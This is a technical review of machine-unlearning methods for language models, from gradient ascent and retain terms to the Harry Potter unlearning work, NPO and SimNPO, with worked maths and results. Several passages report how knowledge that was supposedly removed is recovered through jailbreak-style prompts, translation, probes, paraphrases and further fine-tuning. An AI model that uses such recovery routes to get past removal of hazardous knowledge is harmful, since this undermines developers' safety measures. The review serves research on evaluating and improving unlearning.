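In the December 2022 version of their paper, Jang and colleagues claimed that unlearning caused "little to no degradation" and sometimes improved the model. The evidence for improvement came from the Lambada benchmark, where the best runs gained between 7.9 and 10.1 points. Those gains depended heavily on which passages the model was made to forget. The 125M-parameter model scored 37.6 before unlearning and between 2.6 and 45.6 after unlearning one of five sets of 32 passages.

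The runs with the largest gains also look worse on other tests. In the 1.3B model's best Lambada run, its Lambada score rose from 57.4 to 67.5 and its average accuracy was unchanged at 49.8, but its dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 5.8. The 2.7B model's best Lambada run also had the lowest dialogue score of that model's five runs. A developer who checked only average accuracy would have seen no problem in either model.

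Scores on individual tasks also moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Over the five main runs at 2.7B, the Lambada score rose by 2.3 points while the score on COPA, a test of cause and effect, fell by 5.8. The COPA set used had only 100 questions, so part of that drop may be chance. In the 128-passage run that destroyed the model's Lambada score, accuracy on medical research questions rose slightly, from 57.0 to 57.9. A badly damaged model can keep a steady multiple-choice score if it keeps choosing the most common answer.

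The clearest warning was a rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On held-out Pile text, the 2.7B model's perplexity rose from 10.4 to 17.9 after it forgot 32 passages, making it about the same as the untouched 125M model's 17.8. On Wikipedia text it rose less, from 16.2 to 21.1. After unlearning, the 125M model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 17.8 to 578.

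Jang and colleagues argue that perplexity is a poor guide here because gradient ascent spreads the model's probabilities more evenly without changing the top-ranked token much. They inferred this from the stable benchmark scores, which support it, but did not check the rankings directly. Flatter probabilities also matter in normal use, because chatbots often pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. The larger models may have kept their ability to choose the right answer from a list but become worse at writing.

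In the published version, Jang and colleagues moved the dialogue results from an appendix into the main table, acknowledged severe damage to the smallest model and to the 1.3B model's dialogue performance, and limited the abstract's claim to larger models. Two years later, the survey *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) still described the deterioration from knowledge unlearning as minimal or negligible.

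## What did researchers add in 2023 to protect the rest of the model?

Jang and colleagues protected the rest of the model only by stopping after a few updates. In 2023, researchers began to build the protection into the loss. Most of their methods share this general form:

total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (retain term)

Gradient descent on this total raises the loss on the forget set, while the retain term penalises damage elsewhere. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty, and λ = 0 gives plain gradient ascent.

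### Two common retain terms

The simplest retain term is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so each update combines ascent on the text to forget with descent on the text to keep. *TOFU* (2024) calls this method gradient difference and, like much later work, credits it to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022). That paper proposes a different method, which trains a separate copy of the network for each task that a user might later want forgotten and deletes the copy on request. This achieves exact unlearning on small image-classification tasks, but the developer has to store a full network for every such task.

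Liu, Liu and Stone also warned against making a model's predictions on forgotten data as wrong as possible. A model that has learned a related task should do better than chance on the forgotten one, so random answers reveal that someone asked for a deletion. This objection applies to gradient difference too, because its forget loss has no stopping point.

The earlier example of the mean shows what the retain term changes. The model's single weight started at 6, and retraining without the number 10 gave 5. With the average loss over the four remaining numbers as the retain term, the slope of the total loss is

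λ(θ − 5) − (θ − 10)

At λ = 1 this slope is 5 everywhere, so the weight still falls without limit. The weight settles at 0 when λ = 2, at about 3.3 when λ = 4, and at 4.5 when λ = 11. Raising λ brings the result closer to 5, but no finite λ reaches it. In a language model the correct final weights are unknown, so the developer has to choose λ by trial and error.

The other common retain term compares the model with a reference model, a frozen copy from before unlearning. Both read the same retain text, and the term penalises differences between the probabilities they give to each possible next token. It measures these differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

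KL = sum over all tokens of *p*(reference) × log( *p*(reference) / *p*(new) )

KL is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose only "tea" and "coffee" can come next, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If unlearning changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, KL is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it changes them to 0.99 and 0.01, KL is about 0.43.

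If the next word in the retain text is "tea", raising its probability from 0.8 to 0.99 cuts the ordinary loss from 0.22 to 0.01, so gradient difference encourages a change that KL penalises. Gradient difference continues to train the model on the retain text, while KL keeps the model close to its earlier predictions, including their uncertainty. Both remain standard baselines, for example in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025).

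### Mismatched answers

Privacy had motivated most earlier work on unlearning in language models, but Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, concentrated on harmful answers, copyrighted text and factual errors. This changed the standard of success from matching a retrained model to making the output differ as much as possible from the unwanted answer. The examples in the forget set did not have to come from the training data, because they represented a general kind of behaviour. Yao and colleagues also assumed that the developer had examples of bad answers but none of good ones, so they accepted blank or nonsensical replies to harmful questions.

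The researchers began with plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, yet the model still gave harmful replies. A high loss means the particular answers in the forget set have become unlikely, but a harmful question presumably has many other harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, the harmful replies had stopped, but the model also answered ordinary questions with nonsense.

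Their method therefore continues for three to five times as many batches after the loss shoots up, and adds two terms to limit the damage:

total loss = −ε₁ × loss(unwanted answer) + ε₂ × average loss(random answers) + ε₃ × KL on normal text

The middle term trains the model to respond to each harmful prompt with unrelated answers taken from the normal data. A model can stop producing a bad answer simply because it has lost the ability to write sentences. The unrelated answers are grammatical, so training on them should make this less likely. It also helps when the model is nearly certain of the unwanted words, because gradient ascent then has only a weak effect.

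Yao and colleagues found that KL worked best as the retain term and that ordinary training on normal text did not preserve performance well. The format of the retain set also mattered. If the forget set is questions and answers but the retain set is book text, the model can learn to change its behaviour for questions on any topic. They therefore paired harmful questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with factual questions from TruthfulQA.

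An automatic classifier judged the replies to 200 harmful prompts that had not been in the forget set:

| Model | Harmful before | Harmful after ascent and KL | Harmful after ascent, mismatch and KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53% | 3% | 7% |
| OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5% | 1% | 3% |

The paper labels the version without mismatched answers "GA", for gradient ascent, but according to the paper's settings, that version kept the KL term. Both versions generalised to new harmful prompts, but most of the replies were blank or meaningless strings. Training OPT-1.3B to give a fixed refusal instead of random answers worked about as well, with harmful replies to 3% of new prompts. A fixed refusal also seems more useful in a chatbot.

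The evidence for mismatched answers is mixed. On normal questions, they raised the score from an automatic judge of answer quality for all three models. But they made the answers from OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 less similar to the original model's, a similarity the KL term was supposed to preserve. On harmful prompts, they made OPT-1.3B's replies much more varied and Llama 2's much more repetitive. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) later tested the method without mismatched answers, because they are better suited to question-and-answer data.

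For the copyright test, Yao and colleagues first trained the models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to make sure they had learned it, then made them unlearn part of it, with other books as the retain set. Before unlearning, Llama 2's continuations of 200-character prompts from the book were close enough to the real text to count as leaks 81% of the time. After unlearning, the rate was 0% or 1%, even for passages outside the forget set. The model mostly repeated a single character, whereas one that had never been trained on the book would have written an ordinary sentence.

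In the test on factual errors, the forget set held wrong answers to deliberately misleading questions, while the retain set held straightforward questions. With mismatched answers, Llama 2's error rate on new misleading questions fell from 45.5% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues point out that the model only had to learn which type of question not to answer. Avoiding such questions may be enough for a chatbot, but it doesn't correct any false information the model has learned.

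### Small added layers and a teacher

Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, kept privacy as their motive but left the original weights unchanged. They inserted small "unlearning layers" into the network and trained only those, about 0.5% of the parameters. The frozen original acts as a teacher, and the model with the added layers is the student. The student learns to agree with the teacher on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set:

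total loss = α × KL(retain set) − KL(forget set) + λ × task loss(retain set) − γ × masked-word loss(forget set)

Here KL is the divergence between teacher and student. The task loss preserves the model's performance on its task, such as classifying reviews. The masked-word loss measures how well the model fills in words hidden from a text, so subtracting it makes the forgotten text harder to recover. Training alternates between full passes over the retain set and full passes over the forget set, which is more stable than mixing the two goals in each update.

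They used T5, a family of models that turn one text into another, with a base version and one of 3 billion weights. In one task, the model had learned to classify 20,000 film reviews as positive or negative. Chen and Yang picked names of films, actors and directors at random and asked the model to forget the reviews that mentioned them. These are the accuracies for the base model after forgetting 0.5% of the reviews:

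| Model | New reviews | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained | 92.8% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Gradient difference | 92.0% | 97.3% | 68.6% |
| Chen and Yang's method | 93.0% | 100% | 65.7% |

Their method did less collateral damage than gradient difference, which they call "Reverse-Gradient". They also count their method's lower accuracy on the forget set as better forgetting, but by the standard of the retrained model it is worse. The retrained model had never seen the forgotten reviews, yet it classified 92.5% of them correctly because it could tell a positive review from a negative one. A model that gets a third of one group of reviews wrong and everything else in its training data right has been trained to fail on that group.

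Chen and Yang checked whether a classifier could tell forgotten data from retained data using the model's internal representations. After they used their method to forget 1% of the reviews, the classifier was right 56.6% of the time, close to the 55.0% for the retrained model and below the 62.6% for gradient difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who already has a labelled review could instead check whether the model gets it wrong.

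The method came closer to matching retraining when the task was summarising conversations. After the base model unlearned 0.5% of the conversations, the word overlap between its summaries of them and the human-written ones fell from 70.2 to 38.4, compared with 42.4 for the retrained model. The method also helped correct for wrong labels. Chen and Yang mislabelled 10% of the film reviews, and unlearning those reviews raised accuracy on new ones from 91.8% to 93.0%, slightly above the 92.5% from retraining.

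They then removed one part of the loss at a time. Without the KL terms, accuracy on the forget set stayed at 90.8%, so most of the forgetting came from training the model to disagree with the teacher. Without the task loss, accuracy on new reviews fell to 91.0%. The masked-word loss had little effect on classification but made hidden words in the forgotten reviews harder to guess.

To handle a series of deletion requests, the developer can train separate layers for each one and merge them with a formula that needs no further training. In one test with three requests, the model scored 92.4% on new reviews with the merged layers, compared with 91.0% with a single set of layers trained on each request in turn. But because the original weights never change, removing the added layers would restore everything the model had forgotten. The method therefore protects private data only while the developer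 controls access to the model's files.

### Replacement words for Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's open chatbot model, forget the Harry Potter books without using gradient ascent. They argued that ascent penalises the wrong things. If a character says "my name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. If the text names Harry's best friend as Ron, ascent slowly lowers the probability of "Ron" until the model predicts "Hermione" instead.

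They asked what a model that had never read the books would say next, and trained towards that word. To estimate it, they first did the opposite of unlearning. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and on generated discussions of them, about 3 million tokens in total. This "reinforced" model leans towards Harry Potter even without a cue. Words whose raw scores rise during this extra training are probably specific to the books, so the formula pushes them down:

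generic score = baseline score − α × max(0, reinforced score − baseline score)

The baseline is the original model. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. For example, after "Harry went back to class, where he saw", the baseline might score "Ron" at 9 and "the" at 7, and the reinforced model might score them at 10 and 6.5. The generic score of "Ron" is then 9 − 5 × 1 = 4. The score of "the" did not rise, so its generic score stays at 7, and "the" becomes the new target.

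This fails when the baseline already gives a name a probability close to 1, because extra training barely changes the score. It also fails if the reinforced model's top prediction is "Hermione" where the baseline's is "Ron", because the method lowers the score only for "Hermione". Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4, a more capable model, compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch".

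The complete procedure has four steps:

1. Replace the dictionary terms in a passage and run the original model on the result. Its scores serve as the baseline scores in the formula.
2. Run the reinforced model on the unaltered passage.
3. Apply the formula at each position and take the word with the highest generic score as the target.
4. Train the original model to predict these targets when it reads the unaltered passage.

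Substitution can make the model inconsistent. A sentence such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" would train it to finish with "Jon". To prevent this, Eldan and Russinovich left repeated names out of the loss and lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

The method has no retain term. It protects the rest of the model by using plausible continuations in ordinary English as targets and by training for only about 150 updates.

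To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich gave the model 300 prompts about the books and had GPT-4 grade the completions for details that revealed familiarity with the series. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 updates, mostly in the first 20. Scores on seven general benchmarks dropped by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Yao and colleagues criticised this kind of reply, arguing that giving no answer is better than giving a false one.

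Both parts of the method contributed. The reinforced model alone failed on basic prompts, such as one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could reach the same familiarity score but lowered benchmark scores more. Eldan and Russinovich also acknowledged limits. The model still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools, and the method might work poorly on non-fiction, because ideas have no distinctive names to replace. They released the model so that others could look for remaining knowledge.

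### Did the model forget Harry Potter?

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) confirmed the forgetting on the original measure of familiarity with Harry Potter. The unlearned model scored about 0.09, which was higher than Eldan and Russinovich had reported but still 77% below the original model's score. Telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter also lowered its score, but by less.

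On average, the unlearned model also stayed less familiar with the books than the original when prompted in Spanish or Russian, although the original did poorly in those languages too. But *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) printed replies in which the unlearned model, asked in Russian, correctly identified Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape.

Other tests recovered more knowledge of the books. Prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions raised the familiarity score modestly, as did giving the model some background about the series. Further training on excerpts from the books brought the score close to the original model's.

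The most damaging result came from 1,239 trivia questions about the Harry Potter series, which Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse on questions with two options. The researchers suggest that the familiarity score was unusually favorable to the method. To get a high score, a model has to produce Harry Potter vocabulary, which the training discouraged, but it can choose between A and B without producing any.

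They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, with a small gap for hard ones. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so this result alone would not show that the model can still recall the books. Together with the trivia scores, it is strong evidence that much of the knowledge remained.

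In their abstract, Eldan and Russinovich claimed that they had effectively erased the model's ability "to generate or recall" Harry Potter content. The evidence supports the claim about generation far better than the claim about recall. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another re-examination, also argued that removal is harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported. A model that no longer writes in the world of the books may still be useful to a publisher worried about copied prose.

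The eighth test measured collateral damage. The model became less familiar with four of five related subjects, with significant losses in English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had expected the model might also forget related material, such as encyclopedia articles about the books, and suggested restoring it with further training. Their seven benchmarks tested common sense, science and reading, so they could not detect this damage.

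### What a retain term leaves unprotected

A retain term would have prevented that damage only if the retain set had included texts on those subjects. Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent to remove Ilse Varnholt's address, with general encyclopedia text as the retain set. If the model also loses the name of her next-door neighbor, the retain term may not change. *LUME* (2025), a benchmark, notes that the protection from gradient difference depends on the size of the retain set and can carry over poorly to new examples.

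Adding text that is closer to the forget set can work against unlearning, because the reference model can still produce Varnholt's address. If the retain set includes a report on her chess matches that begins "Ilse Varnholt, of", the KL term penalises the unlearned model for giving "14 Tanner's Row" a lower probability there than the reference model did. The developer has to include enough of this text to preserve related knowledge without also preserving the address.

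*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds a list of "Boundary" questions to the usual general-knowledge test, which can at least reveal the gaps. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) tries to reduce the damage by updating only the layers that strongly affect the forget set and matter little to the retain set. This method still depends on the retain set, because a layer can look unimportant if nothing in that set uses it.

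Choosing the weights in the loss is also difficult. For Llama 2 with mismatched answers, Yao and colleagues set the weight on ascent to 2 for harmful replies, 0.1 for copyrighted text and 0.05 for factual errors, a fortyfold range. Chen and Yang searched over five values for their weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites another team's result on TOFU, in which a normalised version of gradient difference scored 40% higher on model usefulness than the standard one, with comparable forgetting. Poor balancing may therefore explain some of the damage blamed on ascent. NPO, introduced in 2024, changed the forget loss itself so that its effect weakens as the text becomes unlikely. Without a retrained model for comparison, developers have to set the weights of any loss by test scores, and a setting that scores well may still damage something the tests don't measure.

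## Why does gradient ascent damage the rest of the model, and do bounded losses prevent it?

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) called the damage from gradient ascent "catastrophic collapse". They applied ascent to Llama-2-7b-chat on TOFU, the benchmark about 200 fictitious authors, and tracked how closely the model's answers about the forgotten authors matched those of a retrained model. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the match was best at the sixth step and then got much worse, with or without a retain term. When the task was to forget 5%, plain ascent soon reduced the model's score on other questions to zero, and its answers became gibberish.

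Gradient ascent causes collapse because it keeps changing the model's weights after the model has forgotten the target text, and because the model also uses those weights to process other text. A bounded loss, which cannot fall below a fixed value, addresses the first cause but does not directly address the second.

### A push that does not fade

A language model computes the probability of a token *c* from the raw scores *s*(*k*) of all possible next tokens:

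*p*(*c*) = e^*s*(*c*) / (sum of e^*s*(*k*) over all tokens *k*)

The logarithm of *p*(*c*) is therefore *s*(*c*) minus the logarithm of the sum. Raising the token's own score changes this logarithm at a rate of 1 − *p*(*c*), and raising another token's score changes it at a rate of −*p*(*k*). Ascent moves every score in the direction that makes *c* less likely:

*s*(*c*) ← *s*(*c*) − η × (1 − *p*(*c*))
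*s*(*k*) ← *s*(*k*) + η × *p*(*k*), for every other token *k*

This is where the push of 1 − *p*(*c*) in the comparison with unlikelihood training comes from. Ordinary training uses the same formulas with the signs reversed, so its push shrinks and training slows down as the correct token becomes likely. Ascent makes the token less likely, so its push grows as it succeeds. A token with a probability of one in a million is effectively forgotten, yet the push on it is about ten times as strong as when its probability was 90%.

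Zhang and colleagues make this point with a simple classifier. An example that the classifier has already forgotten still contributes a gradient of roughly constant size, so each further step can move the model's output by a constant amount.

### The weights that other text uses

Pushing a forgotten token's score ever lower would do little harm if the weights behind that score had no other use. Write *g*F for the gradient of the forget loss and *g*R for the gradient of the retain loss. An ascent step changes the weights by η × *g*F. For a small step, calculus gives

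change in retain loss ≈ η × (*g*R · *g*F)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If a model has only two weights, with a forget gradient of (3, 1) and a retain gradient of (2, −1), the inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, so a step of size 0.01 raises the retain loss by about 0.05. If the retain gradient were (−1, 3), the inner product would be zero and, to this approximation, the step would not change the retain loss.

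The step is harmful when the inner product is positive, meaning that ordinary training on the forget set would also have improved the model on the retain set. This is likely for much written text. Most of the words in a newspaper profile of Ilse Varnholt are ordinary English, and learning to predict them helps the model predict other articles. Gradient ascent on the whole profile pushes down the probability of these ordinary words along with the rest.

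The inner product can also be negative. At the exact minimum of the total loss, the slopes for the two sets cancel, as they did in the mean example, and a small ascent step lowers the retain loss. But the approximation omits a second term:

½ × η² × (curvature of the retain loss in the direction of *g*F) × (length of *g*F)²

The retain loss has positive or zero curvature near a minimum, so moving the weights far enough in almost any direction damages the model, even where the forget and retain gradients do not overlap. Gradient ascent does move the weights far, because its gradient does not fade as the forget loss rises.

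The same calculation shows a weakness of retain terms. With gradient difference, the update also includes descent on the retain set with weight λ, and the change in the retain loss becomes

η × (*g*R · *g*F − λ × *g*R · *g*R)

The protective part depends on the square of the retain gradient, which is small while the model still performs well on the retain set. The retain term therefore has a strong effect only after ascent has done some damage. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that the ascent part tends to dominate the updates in gradient difference.

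### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues took their replacement for the ascent loss from a method for training chatbots. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. For each answer, it compares the model's probability with that of a frozen reference model. Its loss is

−(1/β) × log σ( β × log-ratio of preferred answer − β × log-ratio of rejected answer )

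where the log-ratio is log( *p*(current) / *p*(reference) ), σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), and β is a positive setting. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

In unlearning, the forget text can serve as a rejected answer, but there is no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answer from the formula and doubled the loss. The result is negative preference optimization, or NPO:

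NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + *r*), where *r* = ( *p*(current) / *p*(reference) )^β

The loss approaches zero as the forget text becomes impossible, and it can never be negative. Differentiating it gives

NPO gradient = [ 2*r* / (1 + *r*) ] × gradient of log *p*(current)

The last factor is the gradient that plain ascent uses. NPO multiplies it by a weight that depends on how much the model has forgotten. Before the first update, the current model and the reference model are identical, so *r* and the weight are both 1. As the text becomes less likely, both shrink towards zero.

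The following table compares how many steps a given amount of forgetting takes when β = 0.1 and, for illustration, a full-strength step lowers the log-probability of the passage by 1.

| Log-ratio of the passage | NPO weight | Steps with ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.54 | 10 | 14 |
| −20 | 0.24 | 20 | 42 |
| −50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| −100 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

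Gradient ascent and NPO behave almost the same at first, but soon differ sharply. A smaller β delays this, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO never completely stops changing the model, because the weight on its gradient never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues think some drift of this kind is probably unavoidable in unlearning, and aimed to slow it down.

The NPO paper proves a version of this for two-class logistic regression. The theorem assumes that the forget set has no more examples than the model has weights, that the examples are of bounded size, and that they point in nearly perpendicular directions. Under those conditions, the distance from the original model, measured by the change in raw scores on the forget examples, grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The paper bases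 its claim that NPO approaches collapse "exponentially slower" on this result. The theorem involves no retain set, so it shows that NPO slows the model's drift on the forget examples but puts no limit on the harm to other text.

The evidence about other text is experimental. In one experiment on artificial data, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 retain examples and 200 forget examples, then ran 2,000 unlearning steps. With ascent, the model's predictions on the retain set kept moving away from the retrained model's, even when the loss included a retain term. With NPO and a retain term, they drifted slowly and then levelled off. NPO was also more stable on TOFU, where its match with the retrained model reached a plateau, while ascent's peaked only briefly. The retain term still mattered, especially for larger forget sets.

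The methods differ less in short runs, as the table would suggest. When Llama 2 7B is made to forget 1% of the TOFU authors, *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* reports the same usefulness score, 0.599, after plain ascent as after NPO with a retain term.

### SimNPO and the trouble with the reference model

NPO measures forgetting relative to the reference model. Every passage starts with a weight of 1, so one that the reference model could hardly predict counts as much as one it recites perfectly. The developer may have put the unfamiliar passage in the forget set only because it mentions the right name, and training against it damages the model without any useful forgetting.

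Long passages cause a different problem, because the log-ratio adds up over all their tokens. If unlearning lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.5, a 20-token passage has a log-ratio of −10 and a weight of 0.54. A 200-token passage has a log-ratio of −100 and a weight near zero, so NPO has almost stopped lowering its probability. But a token that began with a probability of 0.9 would still have a probability of about 0.55. It would remain the most likely token, and the model could still recite the passage.

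SimNPO, the method proposed in *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the reference model. It builds on a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and adjusts for the length of the answer. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, analyse a form of SimNPO whose weight, apart from a constant factor, is

2*a* / (1 + *a*), where *a* = e^(−β × average loss per token)

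With β at 2.5, the default in the SimNPO experiments, a passage with an average loss of 0.1 per token gets a weight of 0.88, while one with an average loss of 3 gets about 0.001. SimNPO therefore concentrates on text that the model currently predicts well, and length alone does not reduce a passage's weight.

Text that is easy to predict is not always memorised, though. SimNPO will lower the probability of a standard software licence even though a retrained model could still recite it. The method can also stop too soon. In Li and colleagues' tests on TOFU, models trained with SimNPO to forget 5% or 10% of the authors stayed more useful than those trained with NPO, but forgot much less.

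Both methods give one weight to a whole passage. If two tokens in a passage each lose 25 in log-probability, NPO's weight for the passage falls to 0.013, even though the other tokens may be as likely as before. Li and colleagues describe weighted gradient ascent, which avoids this by weighting each token by a power of its own probability. Its overall scores in their TOFU tests were mostly no better than NPO's, so finer weighting does not solve the problem by itself.

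### Damage under a bounded loss

On a harder task, bounding the loss made little difference to collateral damage. Li and colleagues applied several methods to Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot model, to remove knowledge about hazardous biology and computer security. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 58% to 44% with either NPO or SimNPO, and to 43% with gradient difference. All three runs included a retain term. This may be because the weight on the forget text's gradient fades only after that text has become unlikely. If the model also learned much of its general biology from that text, the early steps do the damage, while the weight is still nearly at full strength.

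Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, compared nine methods and also found severe damage from the group that included gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. Models unlearned with these methods answered far fewer general-knowledge questions correctly. When the researchers asked one NPO model about the painkiller Vioxx, it produced a string of repeated, abnormal tokens, the kind of output NPO was supposed to prevent.

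Some of the damage could be mistaken for caution. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option in multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subjects, always in the same position, and models from the gradient-ascent group chose it often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate fell to about chance. The models had learned to favour a position on the list, which is a sign of collapse rather than caution.

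### When the answer moves to a paraphrase

A bounded loss can also avoid collapse and still leave the answer available. Token probabilities must add up to one, so other tokens gain the probability that the unwanted token loses. Gradient ascent raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

Suppose that after "Ilse Varnholt lives at", the model can choose among four tokens. This is the effect of ten ascent steps of size 1 applied directly to their scores:

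| Next token | Before | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| "14" | 90% | 7% |
| "number" | 6% | 82% |
| "the" | 3% | 9% |
| "a" | 1% | 2% |

The model has nearly stopped producing "14" at this point in the sentence. It produces "number" instead, and may well continue with "14, Tanner's Row". NPO multiplies all these changes at a single position by the same weight, so it alters their speed but not their direction.

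Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, a term they borrowed from research on fine-tuning. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 1B was trained with NPO to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. Before unlearning, the model answered a question about the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa by saying that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06. The model instead answered "She mainly writes in English," which shares few words with the original answer but still gives the fact that she writes in English.

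One such answer is weak evidence, because a model that had never heard of the author might also guess English. Li and colleagues compared many answers with those of the retrained model. They collected alternative answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model grade how similar in meaning they were to the original answers. The more probable alternatives were also more similar. After NPO, the model's new answers were nearly as similar as the most probable alternatives and clearly more similar than the retrained model's answers. The grades depend on a language model's judgment, but the retrained model is the right comparison for this question.

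The researchers also tracked probabilities during unlearning. Both ascent and NPO at first made the likely alternatives more likely. Ascent eventually damaged the model so much that the alternatives became unlikely too. NPO was stable enough to avoid this collapse, so the alternatives, including the paraphrases, stayed likely.

Their remedy is to make the model forget its own likely answers as well as the original text. One version penalises the most probable tokens at each position. Another has the model write several confident answers to each forget question and adds them to the forget set. On the hazardous-knowledge task, the second version reduced accuracy on biology questions to 26%, about the level of guessing, and left the MMLU score at 54%. It can also overshoot, because a retrained model would still make confident guesses, some correct by luck, and this method makes those less likely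 too.

### When the forget set resembles the retain set

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that ascent often aims at the wrong target. Suppose a developer chooses the forget set at random from the training data. For the retrained model, those examples are simply new examples, so it should do about as well on them as on any test set. If the forget set has *m* examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most

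2 × e^(−2*m*ε²)

With 1,000 examples, the retrained model has at most a 1.3% chance of showing a gap of five percentage points or more. A model that does much worse on the forget set than on the test set is therefore almost certainly unlike the retrained model, even if it seems to have forgotten thoroughly. Real deletion requests are not random samples, but a person's emails or a newspaper's articles still have much in common with the remaining text.

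Ascent can even start in the wrong direction. This can happen to a model with one weight, trained on many identical examples with a small penalty on the size of the weight. Under the exponential loss that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues use, and with a penalty of 0.1, training ends at a weight of about 1.75. Retraining without some of the copies gives the same weight, because the average loss over identical examples has not changed, so the original model needs no update. But in their version of gradient difference, the average loss on the forgotten copies cancels the average loss on the remaining ones, leaving only the penalty, which pulls the weight to zero.

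They prove a similar result for logistic regression on data made up of separate groups of related examples. For a range of forget-set sizes, the retrained model lies on one side of the original and the result of gradient difference lies on the other. No stopping time can help, because every step moves the model away from the retrained one. Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage. In a small non-linear example, gradient difference moves the model into a different local minimum of the loss, and ordinary training cannot get it out.

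Their experiments used image classifiers and, for each setting, compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings of ascent and gradient difference either barely changed the model or broke it. When the forget set was only ten random images, a few runs appeared to succeed, but identifying them meant choosing the learning rate and stopping time that gave the best final score. A developer without retrained models could not have made that choice. On one larger set, some gradient difference runs improved without breaking the model, using about a quarter of the compute needed for retraining.

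Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers simple models and does not rule out better methods based on ascent. They did not test NPO or language models. Still, the argument about direction applies to NPO's first step, which is identical to an ascent step. After that, NPO slows down as the text's probability falls further below its original value, but the size of that drop does not indicate what probability a retrained model would give the text. A model retrained without the newspaper profile might still give Varnholt's address nearly the same probability as before, in which case NPO would have lowered that probability too far long before its weight faded.

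### The distance from the retrained model's outputs

Zhao and colleagues worked out how far such methods end up from the retrained model. They consider a loss that consists of the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, and they measure the gap between the unlearned and the retrained model's outputs. For linear regression with a single forget example, and with the constants absorbed into the terms, their formula reduces to

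gap on some input = ρ × *k* × *e* / (1 − ρ × *h*)

Here *e* is the retrained model's error on the forget example. The quantity *h*, which they call self-leverage, measures how distinctive that example is compared with the retain set. The quantity *k* measures how strongly a change aimed at the forget example affects the input in question. For inputs in the retain set, they call *k* cross-leverage.

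In the mean example with ρ = 1, *h* and *k* are both ¼ and *e* is 5 − 10 = −5. The gap is −1.25 / 0.75, or about −1.7, which moves the weight from 5 to 3.3, the value found in the previous section for λ = 4. The gap is zero at ρ = 0, when the developer trains only on the retain set, and it grows without limit as ρ × *h* approaches 1.

In this formula, NPO and SimNPO weight the forget example by *w*, so ρ becomes ρ × *w*. A smaller weight shrinks the gap but removes it only if the weight is zero or the retrained model already predicts the forget example perfectly. With many forget examples, the weights also change how much each one contributes, but the overlap with the retain set remains.

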